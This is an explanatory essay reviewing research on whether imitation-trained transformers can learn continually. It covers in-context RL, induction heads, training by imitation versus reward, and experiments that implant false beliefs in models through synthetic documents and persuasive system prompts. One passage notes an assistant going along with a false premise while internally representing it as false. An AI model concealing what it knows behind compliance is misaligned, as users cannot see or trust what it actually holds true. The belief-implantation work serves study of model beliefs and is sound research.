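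Byrnes doubts that any trained transformer can imitate what a large learning algorithm does over millions of steps, and he thinks letting it write out thousands of steps of reasoning makes no difference. In his view, the only practical way to learn what such an algorithm does is to run those millions of steps. But whoever does that is running the learning algorithm itself and no longer imitating it.

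He accepts that imitation would work for an ideal learner. Solomonoff induction is a theoretical method of prediction that considers every possible computer program, gives each a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of length, and keeps the programs that fit what it has seen. One of those programs is the deep Q-network's learning program, including the updates it makes to the network. If that program is 100,000 bits long, Solomonoff induction loses at most about 100,000 bits of predictive accuracy in total before it predicts as well as the program does, however many millions of moves follow. No real computer can run this method. Training a transformer searches only the functions that a transformer can compute, so with unlimited data it ends up with the one that best predicts the data.

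Byrnes applies the argument to a person named Joe. He thinks a language model can imitate Joe as he is today, and can also imitate Joe after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics, because it has read plenty of text by both kinds of people. But he thinks it can't imitate the month of learning itself, at least not in a way that would also let it imitate someone who spends years building a field nobody has written about yet.

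Byrnes meant the argument to be narrow. He says it doesn't imply that language models are stupid or that they can't reach superintelligence. When a reader asked whether he meant base models or finished ones, he conceded that he had been moving between several claims. One was that no training method, including RLVR, can teach a network with fixed weights to learn continually. This claim is stronger than the argument about imitation and needs its own evidence, because RLVR doesn't train the model to copy a teacher.

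The argument has a gap even for imitation. It would be enough for the transformer to get better at new games by whatever method its training produced, even if it didn't reproduce the deep Q-network's million updates. A slow teacher can show a person how to learn, and the person can then learn faster than the teacher. Experiments are needed to find out whether a transformer can do something similar.

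### Training on the record of learning

*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment quite close to the one Byrnes imagines. The researchers trained ordinary RL systems from scratch on many small tasks and saved everything each system observed, did and received as reward while it learned. They then trained a transformer by imitation to predict the next action from the preceding part of a history. Because the systems improve over the course of these histories, predicting their actions well requires some model of how they improve. The researchers then froze the transformer's weights and gave it new tasks.

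In one task, Dark Room, the agent moves around a nine-by-nine grid to find an invisible goal, which it can locate only by the reward it gets on reaching it. Over repeated attempts, the frozen transformer found the goal and then kept returning to it. It also succeeded in a larger room, in a task with an invisible key and door, and in a three-dimensional water maze that it saw as images. A comparison model, trained by imitation only on the behaviour of systems that had finished learning, failed to improve in most of the tasks. Imitating systems that were still learning therefore gave the transformer a way to improve, rather than just a fixed skill.

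When the researchers started both models with a record of poor play in Dark Room, the comparison model kept playing at roughly that level, while the transformer trained on learning histories improved until it was nearly perfect. It also learned from fewer attempts than the RL systems it had copied, although those systems ended up slightly better.

This speed matters for Byrnes's argument because it indicates that an imitator can acquire a way of learning without copying the mechanism behind it. Some of the original RL systems ran up to 100 copies in parallel, all learning from one another, and the researchers saved each copy's history separately. A single history therefore shows faster progress than that copy's own experience could explain. The transformer learned to progress at that faster pace from its own experience alone, so it can't have been reproducing the RL systems' updates one by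 one.

The transformer had little to learn in each task, however. In Dark Room, it only had to find which of 81 squares holds the goal, which is about 6.3 bits of information. The larger room has 289 squares, or 8.2 bits. The task with the key and the door has 6,561 versions, or 12.7 bits, and the transformer had seen fewer than 2,000 of them in training. It still had to discover which version of a familiar kind of problem it was facing, but that is far less than learning a skill like Breakout from nothing.

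A commenter on *Caution when interpreting Deepmind's In-context RL paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar criticism, that in-context RL can learn only from experience still in the context window, which is enough for very simple tasks. Laskin and colleagues found that the transformer needed a context of two to four whole attempts to learn well, and they name long tasks as the main limitation of their method. Byrnes, who is harsher, concluded after reading three papers of this kind that the central idea doesn't really work and that the papers make it look as if it does.

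That verdict seems too strong given the results, since the transformer did improve on tasks it had not seen and the model trained on experts mostly did not. In another test, the transformer chose repeatedly among ten options, and during training the odd-numbered options paid off 95% of the time. When the researchers reversed the pattern, the transformer still learned to prefer the even-numbered options, which is evidence of more than a memorized habit. But Byrnes is right that nothing in the experiment comes near millions of updates.

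*A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews agents that solve new tasks without changing their weights, by using the record of what they have observed and done. In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the best action instead of the action that a learner took. The transformer therefore doesn't have to copy a learner's early mistakes, but someone has to know the best action in every training task.

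*Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* bears on Byrnes's stronger claim, because its networks acquired their way of learning through training and then used it in context. They beat popular methods on Split-MNIST, a test in which a system must learn handwritten digits a few at a time without forgetting earlier ones. The paper also discusses the approach's limitations compared with methods that start from pretrained models. The problems are small, so the results show that networks can learn to learn in context, but not how far this ability extends.

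### What happens inside the context

One reason to expect a limit is how a transformer might learn from examples in its context. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) gave an explicit mechanism for simple problems.

Suppose the context contains two examples, one with input 1 and output 2 and the other with input 2 and output 4. The task is to predict the output for input 3. A linear model predicts w times the input. If w starts at 0, one step of gradient descent on the squared error sets w to the step size times the sum of each input multiplied by its output. That sum is 1 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 10. With a step size of 0.2, w becomes 2 and the prediction for input 3 is 6, which is correct.

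A transformer can reach the same answer without changing any weights. Its attention layers compare the current input with each earlier one and add up the earlier outputs, each weighted by how closely its input matches. In a simplified attention layer, the matches are 3 × 1 = 3 and 3 × 2 = 6, so the weighted sum is 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30. Multiplying this by 0.2 gives 6, as before. One layer can thus produce the same result as one update, and further layers can reproduce further updates.

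Byrnes cites this result when he concedes that in-context learning can stand in for a small number of weight updates. He thinks future language models may be able to match what a group of brilliant people would do in a minute, but he doubts they could match what those people would do in a century. If each layer supplies about one update step, a model with a hundred layers falls far short of a million updates.

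This comparison is only rough, though, because a step in a well-trained network can be larger than a step of ordinary training. The first example in this section's arithmetic needed only one step. A model can also write down intermediate results and read them again, which lets it do more computation than a single pass through its layers allows. *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* (2024) is about networks that run the same layers repeatedly and so could take more steps without more weights. Counting steps is therefore a reason to doubt that models can do long learning in context, but it doesn't prove that they can't.

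### The Bayesian reply

Some researchers conjecture that in-context learning approximates Bayesian inference, in which a learner assigns a probability to each hypothesis and adjusts it as evidence comes in. Bayesian inference is a fully general way of learning, so a commenter on Byrnes's post asked where Byrnes thinks the approximation fails. The options were that in-context learning isn't Bayesian at all, that it approximates Bayesian inference poorly, or that it works well at first and then runs out of capacity.

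Byrnes had no opinion on the first two. He answered that Bayesian inference can do only as well as the hypotheses it starts with, and that the truth about a really new field is far outside the hypotheses available to a language model in its context.

Dark Room shows what he means. An agent that has learned about such rooms might start by giving each of the 81 squares a probability of 1/81. After visiting 40 squares without reward, it should give each of the other 41 a probability of 1/41. But if the reward on some day depends on the order in which the agent visits the squares, and the agent has no hypothesis of that kind, it won't learn this from any amount of evidence.

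A large language model has far more hypotheses than the Dark Room agent, and it can combine them. Its training text includes people proposing ideas, testing them and giving them up, so some of what it has learned may be general methods for forming hypotheses. Byrnes argues the other side with a thought experiment in which a model's context contains a huge textbook on a whole science unlike anything in its training data. He is certain that the model could not understand, criticize and build on the field, because he thinks a model can use concepts fluently only if nearly all of them are already in its weights.

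This is the most important empirical claim in the dispute, and the thought experiment doesn't establish it. Researchers could test a smaller version by inventing a formal subject whose later concepts depend on earlier ones and writing a textbook on it. They could then compare a model that has the textbook in its context with the same model after training on it. If the model with the textbook in context fell further behind as the chain of concepts grew longer, Byrnes would have good evidence for a limit. If both did about equally well, much of the argument from frozen weights would no longer matter in practice.

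### When the weights keep changing

The argument applies only to networks whose weights stay fixed. The commenter who raised Bayesian inference also suggested getting around a limit on capacity by letting the model learn something in context, having it write training data that contain what it learned, training a model on those data, and repeating the process. Byrnes replied that any continual learning in such a system would come from the program that assembles the data and runs the training, not from imitation. He considers whether this would work to be a separate question.

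The distinction between imitation and learning from results is fair, but the two can overlap. Suppose a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program discards the failures, and the developers train the model to imitate its own successes. The loss is the ordinary imitation loss, but the updates are the same as those of the simplest policy gradient with a reward of 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The model imitates at every training step and still learns from results, so a limit on copying human learners doesn't apply to it.

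Another commenter argued that imitation could find the learning algorithm itself. Developers would set up a family of systems that update their own weights during use, and training them to imitate a human learner would select the one that learns most like the human. Byrnes agreed that this could work in principle if the family contained the right algorithm, but objected that the search would be too slow, because each candidate has to run for a long time before anyone can tell how well it learns. He estimates that even ambitious searches of this kind have covered only about 100 bits' worth of possibilities, or around 10^30 combinations. The source code of a learning algorithm contains far more information than that.

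Some readers thought Byrnes had defined continual learning too narrowly. One asked why an agent that writes facts into a database and looks them up later shouldn't count, if the database could eventually hold the contents of a thousand textbooks that nobody has written yet. Byrnes distinguishes storing information from learning new ways of thinking, and compares the database to giving a 15-year-old a set of notes in place of twenty years in a profession. The distinction is sensible, but notes can contain methods, and a reader who understands one method can use it to work out the next. How far an agent can get this way again depends on how well it can use unfamiliar concepts from its context.

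Byrnes doubts that a closed group of language models could invent useful concepts and train them into their own weights. A reader disagreed, citing a recent system for mathematics. Byrnes replied that this system relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs, to identify which of its attempts were correct, whereas people made progress in mathematics long before such programs existed.

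## Experiments on copying in language models

A language model can repeat an odd remark from its context or from its training data. In-context copying is better understood. Interpretability researchers, who study what the parts of a network compute, have found much of the mechanism behind it. Researchers studying copying from training mostly test whether a model comes to answer as if a statement were true, which is a stricter test than whether it can recite the statement.

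### How a model copies from its context

Language models copy text using attention heads, components that bring information from earlier tokens to the position the model is working on. Two heads in different layers can combine to copy. For example, if the context contains "The soup was too loud" and, some lines later, "The soup was too", the heads can copy "loud" as the next word.

1. At every position, a head in an earlier layer stores which token came just before. The position of "loud" now carries the information that "too" preceded it.
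2. At the second "too", a head in a later layer attends to positions that followed an earlier "too", and so to "loud".
3. The later head raises the score of "loud" as the next token.

Researchers call the later head an induction head. In an invented example, this head adds 5 to the score of "loud", which multiplies the word's odds by about 148 and raises its probability from 0.01 to 0.60.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. Induction heads formed abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. In the same window the models suddenly got better at using their context, measured as the difference in loss between the 50th token of a text and the 500th. This difference was below 0.15 before the window and about 0.4 after it. A difference of 0.4 means the model gives the 500th token about one and a half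 times the probability it gives the 50th.

The timing alone could be a coincidence, so the researchers also intervened on the models. Induction heads normally need two layers, and one-layer models neither formed them nor improved much. When the researchers changed the architecture so that a single layer could form induction heads, one-layer models improved too. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the benefit of context. The researchers did not run this removal test on their largest models, and they describe the evidence there as correlational.

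The paper's example from the opening of *Harry Potter* shows a drawback of copying. Once induction heads had formed, the models were better at completing "Dursleys", a name that recurs. They became worse at predicting the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. An induction head in effect predicts that the text will repeat itself, so it is wrong when the writer says something new.

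### Less depends on copying than it seemed

Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might account for most of what models learn from their context. If so, a model's apparent ability to pick up a new task from a few examples would largely be an elaborate form of repetition. Later experiments have made this doubtful.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that a set of examples illustrates. They disabled one type or the other in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, then gave each model ten solved examples and a new case. Because some heads do a little of both jobs, they also tested disabling induction heads while sparing the strongest function-vector heads. In models above a billion parameters, this did about as much harm as disabling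 heads at random. Disabling function-vector heads did much more harm. Yin and Steinhardt attribute most of the conflict with the earlier result to a difference in what was measured, since induction heads do matter for the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. They also found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads during training and that the reverse never happens, so copying may be a stage in learning something more abstract.

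The effect of removing induction heads depends partly on the task. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on synthetic token sequences that they could predict only from earlier tokens in the same sequence. Removing all induction heads reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance. A model with 3 billion parameters did far worse than before but still better than chance.

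Changing the training itself gives better evidence on whether copying has to come first. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained two models with a billion parameters each on the same text. For one model, they left out the loss wherever the current pair of tokens had already occurred in the context, so it gained nothing by copying there. This excluded 31.7% of all tokens, which gives some idea of how much ordinary text rewards copying. On random sequences shown twice, the altered model ended up 66% less accurate than the ordinary one. Leaving the same number of tokens out of the loss at random made almost no difference. After 5,000 steps, a model trained that way repeated sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the model without a reward for copying.

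The researchers then tested tasks whose answers are not normally in the context, such as giving "Cairo" for Egypt after seeing two other countries with their capitals. Over 34 tasks, the ordinary model scored 20.6% and the altered one 19.5%. When the researchers made sure the answer did not appear among the examples, the ordinary model scored 15.1% and the altered one 22.1%, so part of the ordinary model's earlier score had come from copying. These are weak models, and the main comparison rests on one training run of each kind, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that learning from context is fundamentally copying.

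*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with an extra component that copies explicitly. They copied better than ordinary models of the same size, and at one sequence length the rest of the network had only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models. It seems that a network develops induction heads because copying lowers the loss on human text, and develops fewer when another component does the copying or when copying no longer lowers the loss.

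In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found heads that copy whole words by meaning, working alongside the heads that copy token by token. Models also use these word-level heads to translate single words. When the researchers disabled the token-level heads, models paraphrased passages that they would otherwise have copied exactly. Other heads suppress copying, according to the review of earlier work in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025). So even a base model has components that work against repetition, and whether it repeats the remark about the soup depends on the balance between these and the heads that copy.

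### When copying feeds on itself

Sometimes a model falls into a repetition loop, writing the same phrase again and again until the program stops it. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* cites work from 2025 that traces this "repetition curse" to induction heads that dominate the output and proposes restraining those heads to restore variety. However, *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports an earlier experiment in which heads were removed, starting with those that copied least, and copying declined almost in proportion to the number removed. This suggests that nearly all heads contribute a little to copying.

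A small calculation shows why loops are hard to leave. Suppose a model has just repeated a five-token phrase and copies each next token with probability 0.9. The probability that it repeats the whole phrase again is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and on average it will do so about 1.4 more times. If the copying probability is 0.99 per token, the chance of another full repeat is about 0.95 and the average is about 19 more repeats. Each repetition gives the induction heads another match to attend to, so the copying probability can rise from 0.9 towards 0.99 as the loop continues. At a temperature near zero, the model never leaves the loop once copying is the most likely continuation at every step.

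This also suggests why base models are more prone to loops than finished assistants. Text that has repeated a line four times is probably a song, a form or a spam page, so a fifth repetition is a reasonable prediction. Pretraining never includes loops the model fell into by accident, whereas RL on the model's own output can give repetitive answers a low score. In the experiment by Şahin and colleagues, the altered model became less accurate at repeating passages of encyclopedia text as training went on, so changing the loss can reduce repetition without RL.

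People and language models predict repeated text differently. In *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023) asked people to guess the next word in five texts made of repeated passages, and compared their guesses with those of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The guesses agreed closely the first time a passage appeared but diverged once memory began to help. The researchers traced the difference to certain attention heads in a middle layer. When they changed those heads so that a token's influence faded with distance, the model's predictions became much more like people's. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) also gives models' near-perfect memory for earlier words as one reason their predictions are becoming less like people's.

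The people and the models in that comparison were both predicting, so the difference it shows arises before the step from hearing to speaking. A person who heard "the soup was too loud" several pages earlier may not even expect the exact words again, whereas a model still has them in full.

### Training on claims marked as false

The natural way to test copying from training is to label a statement as untrustworthy and see whether the model adopts it anyway. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Believe It or Not* with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an assistant model from Meta. They had another model write 40,000 documents, about 20 million tokens in all, that treated a false claim as established, such as that bakers bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). They then mixed these documents with an equal number of ordinary web pages and fine-tuned the assistant on them using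 the pretraining loss.

A model counted as believing a claim if its behaviour fitted the claim in many settings. The cake model had to write code for a smart oven, estimate a bakery's maintenance budget and answer questions about kitchen safety. The trained models passed for most of the 24 claims. They also answered in line with the claims in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although every document was in English, so they had learned more than the documents' wording.

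In one variant, every document opened with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version listed which parts were untrue. Both notices weakened belief in egregious claims, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. Some researchers call this failure negation neglect. The models could process the notices, since they cited them when asked whether the documents were trustworthy and answered no.

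The imitation loss explains much of this. After the notice, the document still gives 450°F, and the model lowers its loss by predicting that. The notice could protect the model only if training confined the change to texts that carry such a notice, and the loss doesn't require this. Training did confine the change in one version of the experiment, where the researchers fine-tuned the model on chats with an instruction to pretend that the false claims were true. When they removed the instruction afterwards, the model no longer showed the belief. Slocum and colleagues think the training changed how the model role-plays and left its usual truthful behaviour alone. The same instruction protected the model less well when they put it at the start of documents outside a chat.

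Documents that cited real institutions, invented ones or none at all also implanted the claims about equally. The probability the model gave to a false claim beforehand mattered much more, accounting for around 60% of the variation in later belief on most measures. So what the model has already learned does affect how it takes in a new claim, even though the cited source doesn't. Claims it considers improbable need more documents and hold less firmly.

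This is close to a direct test of the first step in Byrnes's argument, and it supports him. The comparison with humans is less certain, because nobody knows what a person would believe about cakes after reading 40,000 articles that each began with the same warning. Belief usually appeared in the models after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, which is far more exposure than one odd remark by Bob.

The experiment also distinguishes believing a claim from repeating it. After the simplest form of training, models brought up the false claim in conversations that had little to do with it. The researchers then put a short tag in front of each document, excluded the tag from the loss and mixed in the ordinary web pages. Models trained this way mentioned the claim unprompted much less often, but believed it almost as firmly. This training changed what the models treat as true more than what they volunteer,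 which is closer to what Byrnes says happens in Alice than to what a simple account of copying would predict.

### Sources with a track record

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model can learn which sources to trust. They mainly used the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an openly available model family. They replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and gave the model definitions linking aliases to people, each beginning with one of two random strings. In the first stage of training, the model also saw questions and answers about the aliases. These answers always agreed with the definitions that began with one string and never with those that began with the other. For example, if a reliable definition linked "xyz" to Cleopatra, the answer to a separate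 question might be that xyz was a queen.

In the second stage, the model saw only definitions of new aliases, with no answers to confirm or refute them. Afterwards, it answered questions about those people better if the reliable string had introduced the definitions. The first stage had therefore led the model to learn more from later definitions introduced by that string. The effect was small but consistent over 20 repetitions. It became noticeable at about a billion parameters, grew with model size, and disappeared when the string did not predict reliability.

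The loss on the definitions was nearly the same for both strings. The model had learned to reproduce the unreliable source about as well as the reliable one, but it relied on the unreliable source less. Testing only whether the model could continue each definition would not have revealed this difference.

That is some evidence against the view that imitation must absorb everything alike, but I would not rely on it heavily. On one test, the model did even better with definitions marked by a third string, which it had never seen, than with those marked by the reliable string, and the researchers say they cannot explain this. The model may have learned to discount a bad source more than to rely on a good one. All the experiments also used toy data.

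The source may have mattered here but not in the cake experiment because only here did the training data make it informative. Krasheninnikov and colleagues arranged the data so that the string predicted which statements would help with other text, and they trained the model on that text too. In the documents by Slocum and colleagues, an Oxford professor and a nameless writer made the same claim, and nothing else in the training showed either of them to be wrong. A label seems to change what a model learns when attending to it has lowered the model's loss. Attending to a plain statement that a document is false apparently hasn't lowered the loss enough to matter, or the model doesn't apply the statement while training.

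### Knowing the sentence without its consequences

Models can also fail in the opposite way, by learning a sentence and little else. For *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't* (2025), Han and McClelland taught the same statements to people and to three models with about 70 billion parameters. The statements ranked five famous Americans by their supposed skill at chess. Each statement compared two neighbours in the ranking, always naming the pair in the same order. The test included reversed pairs and pairs further apart in the ranking.

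All the fine-tuned models learned the original statements perfectly but scored at chance on the reversed ones. Over the whole test they averaged 79% when the ranking placed Einstein above Elvis Presley and 73% when it placed him below. The 54 people who had learned the statements well enough scored 90% and 86% in the same two cases. The comparison somewhat favours the people, because it excludes the quarter or so of recruits who did not reach the required accuracy.

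Many of the successful participants said they had turned the separate statements into one ordered list without being told to. The models did better with the statements in their context instead of their weights, but still did worse than the people. They matched the best participants only when the researchers supplied the ordered list. So part of what distinguishes Alice may be the work she does on a remark after accepting it, such as asking Bob her question. Slocum and colleagues got their broad effects with thousands of varied documents about each claim. They found that it was the variety that made a belief spread to related topics, and a person seems to produce some of that variety herself.

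### When a model stops going along

Slocum and colleagues measured how easily a finished assistant can reject a claim in its context. Besides training a model on documents to implant claims, they tried to implant the same claims through the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. They had another model write 20 persuasive prompts for each claim and kept the best. The assistant then used the claims in its work almost as readily as a model trained on the documents, except when the claims were egregious. Its other answers, however, suggested that it was not fully convinced.

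The prompted model gave up the claim under pressure. Its belief fell sharply when the researchers told it to answer from common sense and first principles, and also when a second model argued against the claim over four turns. The debate result alone could reflect sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they seem to want to hear, including agreeing with their mistakes. But the models trained on documents faced the same opponent and mostly kept their belief, sometimes trying to persuade the opponent, so sycophancy alone can't explain why the prompted model yielded. The researchers also examined the networks' internal activity with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones. They found that the network represented claims from the prompt differently from things the model had learned as true.

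This assistant went along with a false premise while carrying information that it was false. A person at work may do much the same with a manager's instruction. In some ways this is more worrying than copying or asking "huh?", because the user sees only the compliance.

Training can change how far a model trusts its prompt. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports an attempt to make a model treat any false fact in its prompt like one it had learned in pretraining. The researchers fine-tuned the model on documents about many invented facts, with each fact stated before its document. On some tests this worked almost as well as training on a single fact, but on others it fell short. The model's belief kept rising as the number of training facts grew. Ordinary imitation was enough to make the model more credulous, and examples of people questioning false statements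 could presumably make it less so.

It is harder to establish whether a model's "huh?" would express a failure to understand. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, tried to measure comprehension and production separately in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and concluded that the test could not be made valid. Suppose a model comprehends if it gives the right word a higher probability than one wrong alternative, and produces if it gives the right word the highest probability of all. Both scores come from the same set of probabilities, so a model that passes the production test also passes the comprehension test. This is a preprint by one author on small models, but the logical point doesn't depend on size. An experimenter would therefore have to look inside the network, as the linear probes do for truth.

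### Base models, assistants and the missing question

The description "copies where a person would query" fits a base model fairly well if the remark is in its context and the text gives no sign that anyone will answer. Its induction heads then make it more likely to repeat the remark's words after the same opening. The description fits less well if the text is a conversation, where the likely next line may be someone else's puzzled reply. It is mostly wrong about how current assistants reply, since even the 2024 Llama model could identify a false document when asked and abandon a false premise when challenged.

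Copying is a much better description of what training does, and here the assistant has no advantage over a base model. The Llama model that could identify a document as false still learned from it. Alice asks her question before she decides what to make of Bob's remark. A model can't ask questions during a gradient step, and its ability to judge the text is not guaranteed to affect the size or direction of the change. Developers could make the choice of training documents depend on such judgments by having a model review them and dropping those it rejects, but the imitation loss itself would stay the same.

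None of these experiments counted how often a model asks what someone meant, or followed one model from pretraining through RL to see when it began to challenge false premises, so they don't show how much of an assistant's questioning comes from imitating people who ask questions. Imitation could teach a model the form of such questions, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues showed that the imitation loss can make a model somewhat selective about sources without any reward. RL could then make the model ask more often where questions lead to better answers, or less often if the people who rate responses prefer an immediate answer to a clarifying question.

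## Experiments that compare training by imitation with training by reward

It is hard to tell how much of a finished assistant's behaviour comes from imitation and how much from reward, because developers apply one on top of the other. Board games allow a cleaner comparison because researchers have built strong players of the same game both with and without human examples, and can play them against each other to see which is better.

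### Go, with and without human games

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016, was first trained by imitation. In the paper Silver, Huang and colleagues published that year, a policy network learned to predict the next move in 30 million positions from an online Go server, and it predicted 57% of moves correctly in games it had not seen. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself, and a policy gradient made the moves from won games more likely. The copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games. A separate value network learned from further self-play to estimate which side would win from a given position. During a match, AlphaGo searched through continuations, using the policy network to pick moves to examine and the value network to evaluate the resulting positions.

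Training by imitation took about three weeks on 50 graphics processors, by policy gradient about a day, and the value network about a week. For the search in real matches, the team used the imitation network, which worked better there than the RL copy even though the copy was the stronger player. They suggested this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas RL had concentrated on the single best one.

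Even so, AlphaGo could find moves that people would hardly ever play. Its 37th move in the second game against Lee surprised professional commentators, and DeepMind reported that the program had estimated the chance of a human choosing it at about 1 in 10,000.

AlphaGo Zero (2017) used no human games. Its single network started with random weights and output both move probabilities and an estimate of the winner. Before each move in self-play, the program ran a search of 1,600 simulations guided by this network. Training moved the network's probability for each move towards the share of simulations that began with that move. If the network gave a move a probability of 0.01 and 60% of the simulations began with it, the target was 0.60. This is the same loss as in imitation, but the demonstrator is the program's own search instead of a person. The network therefore got a full set of targets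 at every move, which is far more information than one win or loss at the end of a game.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee, which had taken months to train. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version 100–0. AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in December 2017, applied a more general form of the method to chess, shogi and Go. In chess it overtook Stockfish, a leading program, after about four hours, although it used 5,000 specialized chips to generate games.

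The AlphaGo Zero team also trained a network of the same design by imitation. This network predicted about 54% of professional players' moves, compared with about 49% for the network that had learned from self-play for three days. But the self-taught player beat the imitator within its first day of training. Similarly, in chess, the Maia project (2020) trained networks on amateurs' games, and they predicted amateurs' moves better than Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Predicting people's moves and playing well are therefore different skills, though they overlap a good deal, since a program that started with only the rules matched professionals on about half their moves.

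### Does the human start do harm?

The 100–0 match doesn't isolate the effect of human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network and a better search than its opponent. Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Position: General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, ran a controlled comparison on a smaller, 9×9 board. One agent learned by RL from scratch. Another imitated games by the top 100 players and then went through RL with a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from their starting values. The agent trained from scratch won every game against a pure imitator. Against imitation followed by RL, it won 66% of games when the penalty was weak and 92% when the penalty was five times as strong.

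Han and colleagues see this as a warning about language models, which are trained in the same order as AlphaGo. But they accept that both routes could lead to the same play without the penalty and with unlimited training. The handicap in their experiment therefore seems to come mostly from keeping the learner close to the human play it started from.

They also argue that developers of language models generally can't drop the penalty, because the model would drift into gibberish that earns reward. This looks too strong for RLVR. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce a Chinese reasoning model, lists several projects that got strong results without the penalty. One project found that the penalty kept the model so close to its starting point that its scores levelled off. Two others kept it and also reported large gains. An exact check is harder to fool than a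 reward model that estimates human approval, which may be why the penalty matters less in RLVR.

### Minecraft, where reward alone found nothing

OpenAI's Video PreTraining (VPT), from 2022, is the opposite case. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues wanted an agent to play Minecraft, an open-ended building game, with a keyboard and mouse. The goal was to make a diamond pickaxe, which takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes. The internet has a huge number of Minecraft videos, but they don't show which keys the player pressed. Byrnes's film-frame example describes the same gap between observation and action. The team paid people to play for about 2,000 hours and recorded their actions, then trained a network on these recordings to infer the player's action at a given moment from the frames before and after it. They used this network to label about 70,000 hours of online video, and trained an agent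 to imitate the players in the labeled videos.

With RL added, the agent made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games. The team rewarded each item needed along the way, but an agent that began RL with random weights still earned almost no reward. At 20 actions a second, a ten-minute game has 12,000 actions, and an agent pressing keys at random rarely even chops down a tree. Without a KL penalty, the imitation-trained Minecraft agent lost skills before it got far enough to earn reward for them, and it stalled at early items such as planks and crafting tables.

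The two games differ in how soon a beginner gets informative reward. A random Go player wins about half its games against another random player, so there is something to reinforce from the first game. Dwarkesh Patel's essay *bits per sample* gives this as a reason self-play has worked so well, since an opponent of nearly equal strength keeps the result uncertain, and an uncertain result carries the most information.

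Go also has exact rules, so a program can work out precisely what any move does to the board and who has won. AlphaGo Zero played about 19 games a second. Most human work can't be simulated and scored like this. A lawyer can't test a contract in a thousand simulated disputes, and she may wait years to learn whether a clause holds. Even Han and colleagues, who want to replace imitation with reward in pretraining, call RL from scratch infeasible in natural language, with its vocabulary of about 40,000 tokens. They propose starting with synthetic tasks that have a much smaller vocabulary.

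### What RLVR adds to a pretrained model

DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) was an early sign of how much RLVR can add to a language model. DeepSeek applied RL to a base model without supervised fine-tuning first. The model's first-attempt score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Despite its name, R1-Zero resembles AlphaGo more than AlphaGo Zero, because its base model had already learned to imitate trillions of tokens.

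A rise like this could mean that the model solves problems it couldn't solve before, or that it now reliably solves problems it used to solve only occasionally. Researchers try to distinguish these possibilities with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model has a 5% chance of solving each one per attempt. After RL, the model has a 90% chance of solving one problem per attempt and never solves the other. Average pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%. But with 14 attempts per problem, the base model reaches 51% while the RL model stays at 50%, and with 256 attempts the base model almost certainly solves both problems.

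Yue, Chen and colleagues found this kind of crossover in mathematics, programming and image-based problems in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its RL-trained version when both had 128 attempts at each problem. In another experiment, RL raised first-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share solved within 256 attempts fell. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the RL model could.

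With so many attempts, a model might reach a correct number by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. For 24 of the base model's 25 problems, at least one line of reasoning was valid, so luck explains little of the result. The researchers also raised the RL model's temperature to make its answers as varied as the base model's, but the RL model still fell behind. The narrowing resembles what DeepMind saw in 2016, when the RL copy of AlphaGo's policy network was the stronger player but the worse source of moves to consider.

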